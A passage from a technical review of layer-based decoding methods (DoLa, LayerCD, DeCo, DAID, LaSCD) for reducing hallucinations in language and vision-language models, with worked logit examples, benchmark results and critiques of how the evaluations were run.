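*PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how little an early layer can contribute. On 1,000 trivia questions, it compared Llama-3.1-8B's full prediction with the prediction from the layer DoLa selected. The early prediction had an average entropy of 11.75, against 1.37 for the full model. The maximum for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is 11.76, so the early layer rated all tokens as nearly equally likely. The two predictions had, on average, only 0.43 of their top 25 tokens in common. Subtracting a nearly constant number from all of the full model's scores leaves its ranking of tokens almost unchanged.

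Yu and colleagues instead subtract the output of a copy of the model that skips a few layers but still runs through the last one. With this copy, the two top-25 lists shared 15.5 tokens on average. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, their method raised accuracy from 38.6 to 42.8 percent, while DoLa reached 38.7. On the trivia questions, the method gained only half a point.

The selection rule tends to choose such uninformative layers. In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) found that DoLa picked layer 16, the earliest layer in the upper half, over 80 percent of the time for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, so the selection is nearly fixed.

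They chose the layer using three rules based on attention instead of the divergence between predictions. The rules select the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's, is most widely spread, or is most concentrated. Selecting the most concentrated attention raised LLaMA-7B's score on the strictest version with several correct answers from DoLa's 30.5 to 36.5, but lowered accuracy on questions with one correct answer from 34.6 to 33.4. With Mistral-7B, all three rules scored within 0.2 points of DoLa on TruthfulQA.

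Sakai and colleagues also report that DoLa itself raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 30.8 to 35.1 percent, but Da Silva and colleagues found no change in the same model. The scoring may explain the difference, since Sakai and colleagues followed DoLa's original evaluation protocol. Neither study found a gain for Mistral on FACTOR's news questions, where the original tests included the softmax.

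### The most confident errors

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, studied factual errors to which a model gives an average token probability of at least 95 percent. In LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, DoLa removed 27 of 324 such errors (8.3 percent) and kept 97.1 percent of the correct answers. This was the best result among five methods that don't retrain the model. DoLa is unlikely to do much better on these errors, because with the usual threshold its constraint leaves only one candidate token when the top token's probability is above 91 percent.

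In a second test, Huang and colleagues tried 24 configurations of layer contrast on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers. They accepted only configurations that kept at least 97 percent of the correct answers. The best of these corrected only two to four more answers than they made wrong.

Subtracting layer 20 in Mistral-7B looked slightly better, repairing 22 errors and losing 16 correct answers, but it failed the 97 percent requirement. The balanced sample also overstates its benefit, because on the full set of questions Mistral gave 4,133 confident correct answers and 1,366 confident wrong ones. At the same rates, the subtraction would repair about 150 wrong answers and break about 331 correct ones.

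One setting in Qwen-8B, which subtracted layer 35 of 36, kept only 1 percent of the correct answers. DoLa's plausibility constraint would have preserved most of them, since the model gave its first token a probability of almost 1. The 24 configurations are therefore better evidence about subtraction without this constraint than about DoLa as published.

### What changes when the fact is in an image

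All these tests measure recall of facts that a model learned in training. In visual hallucination, the relevant fact is in the input, and the model can extract much of it by the middle layers. Subtracting an early layer's output therefore helps only if that layer already reflects the false expectation but not yet the evidence against it.

Layer contrast might work in LLaVA, whose middle layers tended to favour "yes" in the errors Zhang studied. Subtracting such a layer would push answers towards "no". That could remove some invented objects, but the model would also deny more objects that are present, which is the reverse of what Re-Promote did. We would need DoLa's scores on multimodal models to tell which effect is larger.

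### LayerCD moves the contrast into the image encoder

Tong, Xia and Zhou (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding*, look for the false expectation in the image encoder instead of the language model. Their method, LayerCD, assumes that the encoder's shallow layers capture mostly edges and colours, while its deep layers capture objects. When they gave LLaVA-1.5 shallow features, it hallucinated much more often. In their illustration, where the right answer is "white", the model with deep features gives "white" a fair probability alongside "black" and "blue", but with shallow features it is confident in the wrong colours.

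LayerCD runs the encoder once and takes the features from its first and last layers. The language model then processes the question twice, once with each set, and LayerCD combines the logits:

(1 + α) × deep logits − α × shallow logits.

The researchers set α to 1 and use the same plausibility constraint as DoLa, with a threshold of 0.1. With α = 1, the true word overtakes the false one only if

m_shallow < 2 × m_deep.

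If the deep features favour "black" over "white" by 0.4, the shallow features must favour it by more than 0.8.

Both predictions pass through every layer of the language model, so LayerCD avoids the nearly uniform predictions that weaken DoLa. But the projector and the language model were trained on deep features, so errors made with shallow features may come partly from unfamiliar input and may differ from the errors the model makes in normal use. The second run also doubles the computation, according to Tong and colleagues.

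*VaLiD* (2024) had already contrasted layers of the image encoder. It uses the model's uncertainty to choose the layers, according to the decoding survey by Wang and colleagues.

Tong and colleagues tested LayerCD on POPE. The table shows accuracy in percent on COCO images, first with ordinary sampling and then with LayerCD.

| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.21 → 85.77 | 81.83 → 84.25 | 79.04 → 82.09 |
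| Cambrian-8B | 62.47 → 75.65 | 61.18 → 73.87 | 61.23 → 73.97 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 45.67 → 60.79 | 44.78 → 58.83 | 44.81 → 58.06 |

On the adversarial questions, the published precision and recall imply that LLaVA's wrong "yes" answers about absent objects fell from 14.5 to 10.2 percent, while the share of visible objects it recognised rose slightly, from 72.6 to 74.4 percent. The gain therefore did not come just from answering "no" more often.

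The larger gains in the other two models are harder to interpret. Molmo's baseline score was below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Tong and colleagues suggest that training made the models answer "no" too often, but this can't explain a score below 50 percent, because a model that always answered "no" would still get 50 percent. Some other problem must have lowered Molmo's baseline, and LayerCD may have partly corrected it.

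LLaVA improved on all four of MME's hallucination subtasks, most in colour (from 140.67 to 157.00 out of 200) and position (from 117.67 to 133.33). Molmo's counting score fell from 73.33 to 63.33.

### Does the contrast produce the gain?

LayerCD both subtracts the shallow logits and discards unlikely tokens. With subtraction alone, LLaVA's accuracy on the random questions was 62.21 percent. Discarding unlikely tokens as well raised it to 85.67 percent.

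*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that the constraint can raise POPE scores without any contrast. Sampling sometimes draws an unlikely token. The constraint removes most of those tokens, so sampling becomes almost the same as greedy decoding, which does much better on this test. The main LayerCD results compare sampling under the constraint with sampling without it, so we can't tell from them how much the subtraction contributes.

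A comparison under greedy decoding is more informative, because greedy decoding already takes the top token and the constraint alone can't improve it. There, LayerCD raised LLaVA's accuracy on the random questions from 83.19 to 85.67 percent. This is the best evidence that the subtraction itself helps, but there are several reasons to doubt the size of the gain:

- The greedy baseline of 83.19 percent is no better than the sampled one of 83.21, contrary to what *The Mirage of Performance Gains* found. If the greedy baseline is too low, the gain is too large.
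- In Jayakumar and Thilak's test, LLaVA got 83.1 percent of the adversarial questions right without any correction, slightly more than the 82.09 percent with LayerCD. The two studies may have used different prompts and settings.
- Accuracy was 85.33 percent with α = 0.6, 82.45 with α = 0.8 and 85.67 with α = 1. A dip of about three points between neighbouring settings is as large as the reported gain.

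*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested the subtraction more directly. It didn't include LayerCD but studied three methods that use the same formula with a different second run. One adds noise to the image, one adds a misleading instruction, and one, called SID, keeps only the least relevant image tokens. SID is the most similar to LayerCD, since it leaves the input alone and gives the language model poor visual information.

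They took POPE questions that the model had answered with "yes" and measured how far each subtraction moved the answer towards "no". A useful correction would produce a larger shift for absent objects than for visible ones. The AUROC for distinguishing absent from visible objects by this shift was 0.523 with the noisy image, 0.639 with the misleading instruction and 0.691 with SID. Even SID moved answers about absent objects in the wrong direction on average, raising the log-odds of "yes" by 1.61, compared with 3.11 for visible objects.

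In captioning tests, Bendre and colleagues replaced the subtracted differences with random numbers of similar size and kept the constraint. The benchmark scores stayed the same or improved. If LayerCD works better than these methods, the same replacement should remove its advantage over greedy decoding. Tong and colleagues didn't run that control. They also tested only yes-or-no questions, so it is unknown whether LayerCD reduces invented objects in captions.

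## How does DeCo mix an earlier layer into the final one?

DeCo, short for Dynamic Correction Decoding with Preceding-Layer Knowledge, adds an earlier layer's logits to the final ones instead of subtracting them. Wang and colleagues released it in October 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. They based it on their early-exit study, in which true words often scored higher at layers 20 to 28 than the false words that later overtook them. When this happens, adding the logits from one of those layers should help the true word score higher again.

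In one example, a model describing a young man on a skateboard has written "In the background, there is a", and the candidates for the next word are "car", "tree", "park" and "bench". Greedy decoding continues with a parked car and later mentions a backpack. With DeCo, the model writes "tree" and mentions neither the car nor the backpack, so changing one word also changed the text after it.

### From candidates to corrected logits

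DeCo first selects candidate tokens from the final layer's prediction. As in nucleus sampling, these are the most probable tokens that together hold about 90 percent of the probability. The example settings in Wang and colleagues' code repository also include a top-k value of 20, which presumably caps the list at 20 tokens. Earlier layers can give a high probability to tokens that make no sense at that point in a sentence, such as "oreceptor" in a middle layer of GPT-2. The final layer usually gives such tokens a low probability, so they don't become candidates and can't determine which layer DeCo uses.

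DeCo then applies the output head to layers 20 to 28 and chooses as the anchor layer the one where a candidate reaches the highest probability overall. This choice relies on the early-exit finding that the candidate with the highest peak is true more often than not, because the search itself does not identify the true candidate. The finding held more often for layers 15 to 28, but Wang and colleagues kept the narrower range to limit computation.

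The next step sets the strength of the correction. DeCo takes the highest probability that any token has at the anchor layer, which the paper calls max_prob and which is written c below. The corrected logits are

corrected logits = final logits + α × c × anchor logits,

where α is a fixed setting, between 0.1 and 0.6 in the experiments. Any decoding strategy can then choose the token.

The factor c weakens the correction when the anchor layer gives no token a high probability. Suppose the layer gives "umbrella" 2 percent, "bird" 0.1 percent and its most probable token 5 percent, so c = 0.05. "Umbrella" is then 20 times as probable as "bird", a lead of log 20 ≈ 3.0 in logits, even though both are improbable. With α = 0.6, DeCo would add 1.8 to this lead without c, but adds only 0.09 with it.

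### The umbrella example again

For the logits from the DoLa example, DeCo's anchor layer is layer 24, which gives "umbrella" a probability of 0.88. With α = 0.6, DeCo multiplies that layer's logits by 0.6 × 0.88 ≈ 0.53 before adding them to the final layer's logits.

| | Umbrella | Bird | Umbrella minus bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 2.00 | 2.40 | −0.40 |
| Layer 24 | 3.00 | 1.00 | +2.00 |
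| Layer 24 × 0.53 | 1.59 | 0.53 | +1.06 |
| Corrected | 3.59 | 2.93 | +0.66 |

"Umbrella" now leads, and its probability has risen from 40 to 66 percent. In general, the true word's lead m over the false word becomes

m_corrected = m_final + α × c × m_anchor.

When the final layer is wrong and the anchor layer is right, m_final is negative and m_anchor is positive. The true word overtakes the false one if

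α > −m_final / (c × m_anchor).

In the example, this threshold is 0.4 / (0.88 × 2.0) ≈ 0.23. An α of 0.1, the lowest value in the experiments, would leave "bird" ahead.

The same formula limits how confident an error DeCo can reverse. With only two words and α = 0.6, an anchor layer that gives "umbrella" 70 percent can reverse a final prediction of up to 59 percent for "bird". If the anchor layer gives "umbrella" 90 percent, the limit rises to 77 percent, and at 99 percent it rises to 94 percent. The limits can be higher with a full vocabulary, because tokens other than "bird" share the rest of the anchor layer's probability. But DeCo mostly reverses close decisions unless the anchor layer gives one token a very high probability.

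### The update covers the whole vocabulary

Wang and colleagues write that the candidate step keeps out low-quality tokens that earlier layers favour and the final layer doesn't. As published, though, the update adds the anchor layer's logits for every token in the vocabulary. The candidates affect only which layer is used, so a token that isn't a candidate can still have its logit raised enough to be chosen.

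DoLa's plausibility constraint guards against this. DAID, which also adds an intermediate layer, has a plausibility constraint too. Wu and colleagues included it because an intermediate layer's logits can introduce words that fit the image but make the sentence ungrammatical.

The effect of the missing filter depends on the anchor layer. Every candidate ranks above every outside token at the final layer, so an outside token can overtake a candidate only if it is more probable than that candidate at the anchor layer. If the candidate that determined the anchor layer has at least half the probability at that layer, no other token can be more probable there, so no outside token can overtake it.

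The update can favor a token outside the candidate set when no candidate is likely at any of the nine layers. Suppose the best candidate reaches only 5 percent at the anchor layer, while an outside token has 90 percent there, 18 times as much. With α = 0.6 and c = 0.9, the update multiplies the outside token's odds against the candidate by 18^0.54 ≈ 4.8. If the final layer gave the candidate 20 percent and the outside token 5 percent, the outside token becomes the more likely of the two.

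The factor c doesn't prevent this, because DeCo computes it from the whole vocabulary, so the outside token's 90 percent probability makes the correction stronger. Using the highest candidate probability instead would reduce c to 0.05 and leave the candidate well ahead. Wang and colleagues don't report how often an outside token wins, so it is unclear whether this happens often enough to affect real captions.

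### When the correction fails

DeCo can't do much when the final layer gives the wrong word nearly all the probability. If the wrong word, "car", is the only candidate, DeCo selects the layer between 20 and 28 where "car" is most probable, even if the correct word, "bench", clearly leads at another of these layers. If "car" also leads at the selected layer, adding that layer to the final one makes "car" even more probable.

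Even when the true word is a candidate, the anchor layer can give a wrong word a high probability. Suppose layer 22 gives "umbrella" 80 percent and layer 27 gives "bird" 90 percent. DeCo selects layer 27 because its top probability is higher. With the same final logits as before and α = 0.6, the probability of "umbrella" falls from 40 to 17 percent. Using layer 22 would have raised it to 57 percent. The factor c makes this failure worse because it gives the most weight to the most confident layers.

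Zhou, Zhang and Chen (2025) argue in *Extracting Visual Facts from Intermediate Layers for Mitigating Hallucinations* that this happens because the highest probability may come from the language prior. In one of their examples, the model writes "truck" instead of the correct word, "motorcycle". The probability of "motorcycle" first peaked at layer 23 and dropped to a low at layer 24, where "truck" peaked. When they removed the image, the probability of "truck" still rose at the same layers, so at least part of its support came from the text. DeCo would select layer 24 here unless a candidate reached a higher probability at another layer in the range.

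The EVA paper introduces a method that selects a layer by how much its prediction changes when the image is removed, then subtracts the prediction made without the image. In the paper's repeat of the early-exit study, DeCo's selected layer ranked a true word above the hallucinated one in 157 errors, with 259 true tokens in total. EVA's extracted signal did so in 170 errors, with 302 true tokens. The difference of 13 errors is modest, and the paper doesn't give the total number of errors. Like the original study, the comparison includes only errors with a true word among the candidates.

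The addition can also spoil a correct word. If the final layer is right and the anchor layer is wrong, the false word overtakes the true one when

α × c × |m_anchor| > m_final.

DeCo can therefore reverse a correct decision made by a narrow margin as easily as a wrong one. The benchmark scores measure the net effect of both kinds of change, but not how often each occurs.

### The opposite of layer contrast

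DoLa suits errors in which the true word gains on the false one in the later layers but doesn't overtake it, while DeCo suits those in which the true word leads in an earlier layer and then falls behind. Adding and subtracting the same layer can't both correct an error, but adding one layer and subtracting another could. In the umbrella example, a decoder could add layer 24 and subtract layer 8. Wang and colleagues suggest that combining DeCo with earlier methods can improve results, but the test of DoLa and DeCo together in their code repository doesn't support this. With greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5, 45.0 percent of captions contained a hallucinated object. DeCo alone reduced this to 37.8 percent, while the combination reduced it only to 44.2 percent.

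In tests on text-only tasks with LLaMA-7B, DeCo had no clear advantage. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, accuracy rose from 59.8 to 61.2 percent with DeCo and to 64.1 with DoLa. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell from 10.8 to 10.2 percent with DeCo and to 10.5 with DoLa.

The main experiments tested both DoLa and DeCo on four multimodal models. With greedy decoding, DoLa reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 58.8 to 48.4 percent in InstructBLIP, but slightly raised it in the other three models, including LLaVA-1.5 (from 45.0 to 47.8 percent). On AMBER, LLaVA-1.5 with DoLa named more of the objects present, and more of its descriptions also contained an error. DoLa improved the POPE scores of all four models, though by less than DeCo did.

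### Fewer invented objects in captions

Wang and colleagues tested DeCo on four models with about seven billion parameters each: InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL. Each model described 500 COCO images in detail. The table shows the percentage of captions with at least one hallucinated object (CHAIRs), without and with DeCo.

| Decoding | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL |
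|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 58.8 → 41.2 | 31.8 → 27.0 | 45.0 → 37.8 | 46.0 → 42.2 |
| Beam search | 55.6 → 43.8 | 30.6 → 24.8 | 48.8 → 33.0 | 41.8 → 32.0 |
| Nucleus sampling | 54.6 → 43.6 | 32.6 → 30.8 | 48.8 → 42.8 | 49.2 → 43.8 |

The score improved in all twelve comparisons, by 1.8 to 17.6 points. The smallest improvement amounts to nine captions out of 500, which could easily be chance. For LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, the difference is 36 captions, and the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated (CHAIRi) also fell, from 14.7 to 11.1 percent.

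The paper summarises these results as an average suppression rate of about 10.8 percent, which matches the average drop under beam search in percentage points. Over all twelve comparisons, the average drop is 8.4 points, or about 18 percent of the original rate. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of images for tuning α. If the researchers chose α on the test images, the gains may be slightly too high.

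On AMBER, little of LLaVA-1.5's gain with greedy decoding seems to come from mentioning fewer objects. The share of descriptions with an error (Hal) fell from 34.3 to 28.1 percent, while the share of annotated objects mentioned (Cover) fell only from 48.9 to 47.5 percent. AMBER's own CHAIR score fell from 8.2 to 6.6 percent.

A rough calculation, assuming that errors are independent across objects, puts the original descriptions at about five named objects each. Keeping that number and lowering the error rate per object to 6.6 percent would give a Hal of about 28.5 percent, close to the actual 28.1. Fewer errors per object can therefore account for nearly all of the improvement.

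The results are less favourable with beam search. Hal fell from 32.4 to 25.1 percent, but Cover also fell, from 50.7 to 46.8 percent. The same calculation predicts a Hal of about 29 percent, so a little over half of the improvement may come from naming fewer objects. A user who needs a complete description might not want this trade-off.

GPT-4o also rated captions of 100 images from 1 to 10, comparing DeCo with greedy decoding. Accuracy rose with DeCo for all four models, from 5.21 to 7.42 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 5.56 to 7.81 for Qwen-VL. Detail changed little. Coherence fell slightly for every model except InstructBLIP, where it rose. Qwen-VL gained the most in rated accuracy but improved the least on CHAIRs with greedy decoding. This may be partly because GPT-4o's ratings also cover counts, positions and colours, which CHAIR ignores.

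### Yes-or-no questions and other tasks

With greedy decoding, DeCo raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 on POPE from 82.2 to 86.7. Across all models and decoding strategies, the gains ranged from 0.5 points for InstructBLIP with beam search to 18.9 points for MiniGPT-4 with greedy decoding (58.5 to 77.4).

The MiniGPT-4 result overstates how much DeCo improves visual recognition, because MiniGPT-4's baseline is well below the F1 of 66.7 that a model gets by always answering "yes". LLaVA's baseline may also be low. When Guo and colleagues tested FADE, they measured an average F1 of 85.97 for LLaVA-1.5 without any correction, less than a point below DeCo's result.

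F1 alone also can't show which mistakes DeCo corrected. It rises when a model wrongly says "no" to fewer visible objects, even if it wrongly says "yes" to as many absent ones as before. Re-Promote, the simpler form of layer mixing, corrected wrong "no" answers but none of the wrong "yes" answers. DeCo uses later layers and might behave differently, but only separate counts of wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers could show whether it reduces hallucination on POPE.

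With nucleus sampling, DeCo can make the model draw the wrong word less often without changing which word ranks first, because adding two layers that agree makes the prediction more certain. If there are only two words and the true word's logit leads by 2 at the final layer and by 3 at the anchor layer, a correction factor of 0.53 widens the lead to about 3.6. The true word's probability then rises from 88 to 97 percent. As with LayerCD, results with greedy decoding are therefore better evidence of actual corrections.

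MM-Vet is a benchmark of open-ended questions that combine skills such as recognition, reading text and maths. With nucleus sampling, DeCo raised LLaVA-1.5's total score on it from 23.6 to 27.9 and Qwen-VL's from 45.7 to 46.3. Qwen-VL improved at reading text and at maths, but its recognition score fell from 51.8 to 50.5 and its knowledge score from 41.0 to 38.8.

### What happens when parts of DeCo change

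To find out which layers help, Wang and colleagues restricted the anchor layer to one block of four layers at a time. Layers 20 to 28 reduced hallucinations substantially, while layers 1 to 16 and 29 to 32 had little effect.

The formula could explain why DeCo helps little when it uses early layers or those just below the output. If an early layer spreads its probability thinly over the vocabulary, c is close to zero and DeCo adds almost nothing. The lack of improvement therefore doesn't show that early layers contain no visual evidence. A layer just below the output often makes nearly the same prediction as the final one. If the two were identical, the update would multiply all the logits by 1 + α × c, and the ranking of words would stay the same.

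The researchers also moved the selected layer up or down at random by as much as five layers. On 200 COCO images, CHAIRs got worse for all four models:

| | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeCo | 39.3 | 32.4 | 38.8 | 44.5 |
| With a random shift | 45.6 | 33.3 | 42.2 | 47.0 |

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence for choosing the layer anew at each step. But a random shift can move the choice from layer 20 to 15 or from 28 to 32, and layers 15 and 32 both lie in ranges that hardly help. The damage may come from leaving the useful range rather than losing the best layer within it. Comparing DeCo with a fixed layer, such as layer 24 at every step, would distinguish between these explanations.

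Removing the factor c raised CHAIRs from 37.8 to 41.2 percent for LLaVA-1.5, undoing almost half of DeCo's improvement. For Qwen-VL, it rose from 42.2 to 45.8 percent, almost back to the 46.0 percent of ordinary greedy decoding. Example captions generated without c also contained new errors, such as two clocks in a giraffe enclosure. However, c is never above 1, so removing it also strengthens the correction overall, and a lower α might recover some of the loss.

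Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect in EVA, which uses the same factor. When they removed the factor, Qwen-VL's F1 on POPE fell from 86.3 to 84.6, below the 85.2 of ordinary greedy decoding. So mixing in an intermediate layer at full strength can be worse than leaving the final prediction unchanged.

DeCo worked best with α at about 0.6. Much higher values led to unusual descriptions that repeated words. Wang and colleagues suggest lowering α or adding a repetition penalty, as DoLa does. Lowering α keeps the text closer to the model's normal output, but it also raises the anchor lead that DeCo needs to correct an error. Reducing α from 0.6 to 0.3 doubles the required value of c × m_anchor.

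DeCo takes about 1.2 times as long as ordinary decoding, compared with 1.8 times for VCD, which subtracts the prediction for a distorted image, and 5.1 times for OPERA, which adds penalties and backtracking to beam search. DeCo's slowdown roughly matches the extra computation it does. LLaVA-1.5's output head multiplies a vector of 4,096 numbers by a matrix with 32,000 rows, which takes about 131 million multiplications. Applying the head to nine more layers adds about 1.2 billion multiplications to the nearly seven billion that each new token already requires, an increase of just under a fifth.

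## How can a decoder choose the layer to trust?

DeCo uses the layer where a candidate word reaches its highest probability, so a confident wrong word can determine which layer it adds. Four other methods choose layers by signals that don't depend on the candidate words:

- Wu and colleagues published DAID in April 2026. It adds the layer that attends most to the image and subtracts an earlier layer that attends little to it.
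- Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *When Looking Is Not Enough*, introduced LaSCD, which measures how sharply attention varies across the image. It subtracts the layer with the sharpest variation and can also add the one with the least.
- Back, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking for Factuality*, put a short code in the image and look for the layer where the model reads it. They call this tri-layer contrastive decoding.
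- Liu, Deng and Zach (2025), in *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation*, give each layer an energy score based on the size of its logits, and decode from the layer with the lowest score.

DAID and LaSCD both rely on attention, but their evidence about the layers that attend most to the image points in opposite directions.

### DAID: the layer with the most attention to the image

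At each decoding step, DAID gives every layer l a visual attention score:

VAS(l) = (1/H) Σₕ Σₖ A(l, h, k),

where H is the number of attention heads and A(l, h, k) is the attention that head h pays to image token k from the position being predicted. A score of 0.3 means that the layer's heads give, on average, 30 percent of their attention to the image. The layer with the highest score is the "spotlight" layer. The "shadow" layer is the one with the lowest score among the layers before it. DAID then computes

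corrected logits = (1 + β) × (final logits + α × spotlight logits) − β × shadow logits.

Wu and colleagues made this choice because object recognition and attention to the image both peaked at layer 25 in LLaVA-1.5, while attention was low around layer 6, where decoded answers were often wrong. They therefore use attention, which needs no training, in place of a probe. They require the shadow layer to come first so that the decoder subtracts a state that has not yet taken in the image. Without this requirement, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE fell from 85.08 to 83.14 percent.

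In the umbrella example, suppose layer 24 is the spotlight and layer 8 the shadow. With the published settings, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the logits change as follows:

| | Umbrella | Bird |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| Plus 0.8 × layer 24 | 4.40 | 3.20 |
| Multiplied by 1.2 | 5.28 | 3.84 |
| Minus 0.2 × layer 8 | 5.28 | 3.64 |

"Umbrella" now leads, and its probability has risen from 40 to 84 percent. If m is again the true word's lead over the false one, the rule becomes

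m_corrected = 1.2 × m_final + 0.96 × m_spotlight − 0.2 × m_shadow.

Layer 24 contributes 1.92 to the new lead and layer 8 only 0.20, so DAID is mostly layer mixing with a little layer contrast. Unlike DeCo, DAID doesn't weaken the addition when the added layer's prediction has low confidence.

DAID lowered the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 49.6 to 35.9 percent on LLaVA-1.5 and from 32.8 to 24.2 percent on LLaVA-NeXT. Wu and colleagues don't report how many real objects the captions still mentioned, so part of the drop could come from captions mentioning fewer objects overall. On MME's four hallucination subtasks, LLaVA-1.5's total score rose from 559 to 634, mostly because of position questions (113 to 154). Wu and colleagues discuss DeCo but did not compare DAID with it.

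The published ablation results conflict on which of the two layers matters more. In the ablation table, LLaVA-1.5 has a POPE accuracy of 84.57 percent without the spotlight layer and 82.79 percent without the shadow layer. In a separate test of different values of β, however, setting β to zero, which removes the shadow layer, gives 84.57 percent.

The two rows are probably swapped. Reducing α from 0.8 to 0.4 lowered accuracy to 83.44 percent, so at α = 0 it more plausibly fell further to 82.79 than recovered to 84.57. If so, the spotlight layer also accounts for most of the reduction in caption hallucinations. Without the shadow layer, 38.1 percent of captions contained a hallucinated object. Without the spotlight layer, 48.9 percent did, almost as many as with ordinary decoding.

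Over the 20 decoding steps plotted, the spotlight layer was always between 20 and 26, and the shadow layer between 0 and 7. DAID thus adds layers from the same range as DeCo, at least in LLaVA-1.5.

DAID's plausibility constraint keeps only tokens with at least γ times the top token's final-layer probability. Wu and colleagues set γ to 0.1 for captions. They use 0.9 for POPE because nearly all the probability goes to a few tokens such as "yes" and "no". In the umbrella example, the final layer gives "umbrella" e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.67 times the probability of "bird". "Umbrella" would pass with γ at 0.1, but with γ at 0.9 DAID would exclude it and return "bird", regardless of the other layers' probabilities.

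With only two possible answers, a γ of 0.9 lets DAID change the answer only in near-ties, where the leading answer has a probability below about 52.6 percent. DAID's accuracy on POPE was 3.7 points above greedy decoding, so at least 3.7 percent of the questions must have been near-ties if the constraint worked as described. Another explanation is that the greedy baseline, 81.38 percent, was too low. Beam search reached 84.66 percent without any correction, only 0.42 points below DAID.

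The score also loses information because it counts attention to irrelevant sink tokens as attention to the image and averages over heads. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) notes that heads in the same layer can do fundamentally different jobs, so averaging could hide a few heads that locate the umbrella. Wu and colleagues argue that averaging is appropriate because the logits they add come from the whole layer, which combines all its heads.

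### LaSCD: how unevenly attention covers the image

LaSCD starts from a case in which a model answers wrongly even though its attention to the image stays high. Asked whether a cricket bat is under the batter's body, LLaVA-1.5 answers "yes" with a probability of 58 percent, although the bat is not there. Total attention to the image is highest at the layer where the model is most confident in the wrong answer.

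Cao and colleagues therefore measure how much attention differs between neighbouring patches. For each head, they arrange the attention weights on the image's grid, which is 24 × 24 in LLaVA-1.5. For every patch they add up the weights of its four neighbours and subtract four times its own weight. This is the discrete Laplacian, which is zero wherever attention is even. They square the results, add them up, take the square root, and average over heads:

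E(l) = (1/H) Σₕ ‖K ∗ A(l, h)‖,

where K ∗ A stands for the grid of neighbour differences. A head that puts all its attention on a compact block of 2 × 2 patches has an energy of 1.22. If it spreads the same attention over four patches that are far apart, the energy is 2.24.

The method assumes that a model attends to one coherent region when it has found the right object and to scattered patches when it hasn't. In the cricket example, the wrong answer had already begun to rise at the layer with the most energy. "No" overtook "yes" only at the layer with the least energy.

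But energy depends on more than scatter. If all the attention falls on a single patch, the energy is 4.47, twice that of the four scattered patches. A model that correctly focuses on a very small object could therefore look worse than one that attends to patches at random. Energy is also proportional to total attention, so the layer with the least energy might hardly attend to the image. Cao and colleagues' proof that scattered attention raises energy holds only for a fixed amount of attention, and they acknowledge that the score used for decoding depends on both the amount of attention and its shape.

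LaSCD searches layers 8 to 29 and combines three sets of logits:

corrected logits = (1 + α) × final − α × peak-energy layer + β × c × minimum-energy layer.

As in DeCo, c is the highest probability any token has at the added layer. The subtraction is the core of the method, with α = 0.1. The addition is optional, and β is 0 by default, 0.6 for the CHAIR caption test, and 0.2 for HallusionBench, another hallucination benchmark. The decoder can choose only from the final layer's ten most probable tokens, further limited to those that together hold about 90 percent of the probability.

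With β = 0, a true word that trails at the final layer overtakes the false one only if

m_peak < 11 × m_final.

In the umbrella example, the final lead is −0.4, so the peak layer would have to put "bird" ahead by more than 4.4, which is odds of about 81 to 1. In the cricket example, the peak layer would have to give "yes" odds of at least 35 to 1, but "yes" had only begun to rise at that layer. Subtraction at this strength can therefore reverse only close decisions, unless the peak layer is extremely confident.

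If layer 8 is the peak layer in the umbrella example, subtracting it raises the lead of "umbrella" only from −0.40 to −0.34. Adding layer 24 as the minimum layer, with β = 0.6 and c = 0.88, then raises the lead to +0.72.

The caption tests on LLaVA-1.5 show the same difference. Recall is the percentage of real objects that the captions mention.

| Version of LaSCD | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
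| None (ordinary decoding) | 50.0 | 15.4 | 77.1 |
| Subtract the peak layer | 47.0 | 12.3 | 78.5 |
| Add the minimum layer | 43.4 | 12.2 | 75.3 |
| Both | 40.6 | 11.8 | 77.6 |
| Both, always using layer 20 | 45.4 | 12.5 | 78.1 |
| Both, choosing layers by total attention | 48.0 | 12.9 | 78.3 |

The optional addition reduced CHAIRs by 6.6 points, and the subtraction reduced it by 3.0. Recall and caption length stayed about the same with the full method, so its lower error rate didn't come from naming fewer objects.

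DeCo's own tests left open whether choosing a new layer at each step is better than using a fixed one, and the row for layer 20 helps to answer this. When layer 20 is the only candidate, LaSCD both subtracts and adds it. The addition is stronger whenever c is above about 0.17, so this is mostly layer mixing with a fixed layer. This fixed-layer setup achieved 4.6 of the 9.4 points, so choosing a layer at each step accounted for the rest. However, another fixed layer might do better than layer 20.

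The spatial explanation has weaker support. A simpler version treats the image tokens as one line and compares each only with the tokens before and after it, ignoring the patches above and below. Its CHAIRs score was 40.8, nearly the same as the two-dimensional version's.

LaSCD raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy on POPE from 79.83 to 87.16 percent, a surprisingly large gain for such a weak subtraction. On the adversarial questions, accuracy rose from 76.03 to 83.46 percent. But Jayakumar and Thilak measured 83.1 percent on those questions without any correction, so a low baseline may explain much of the gain.

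### Does high attention mark a good layer or a bad one?

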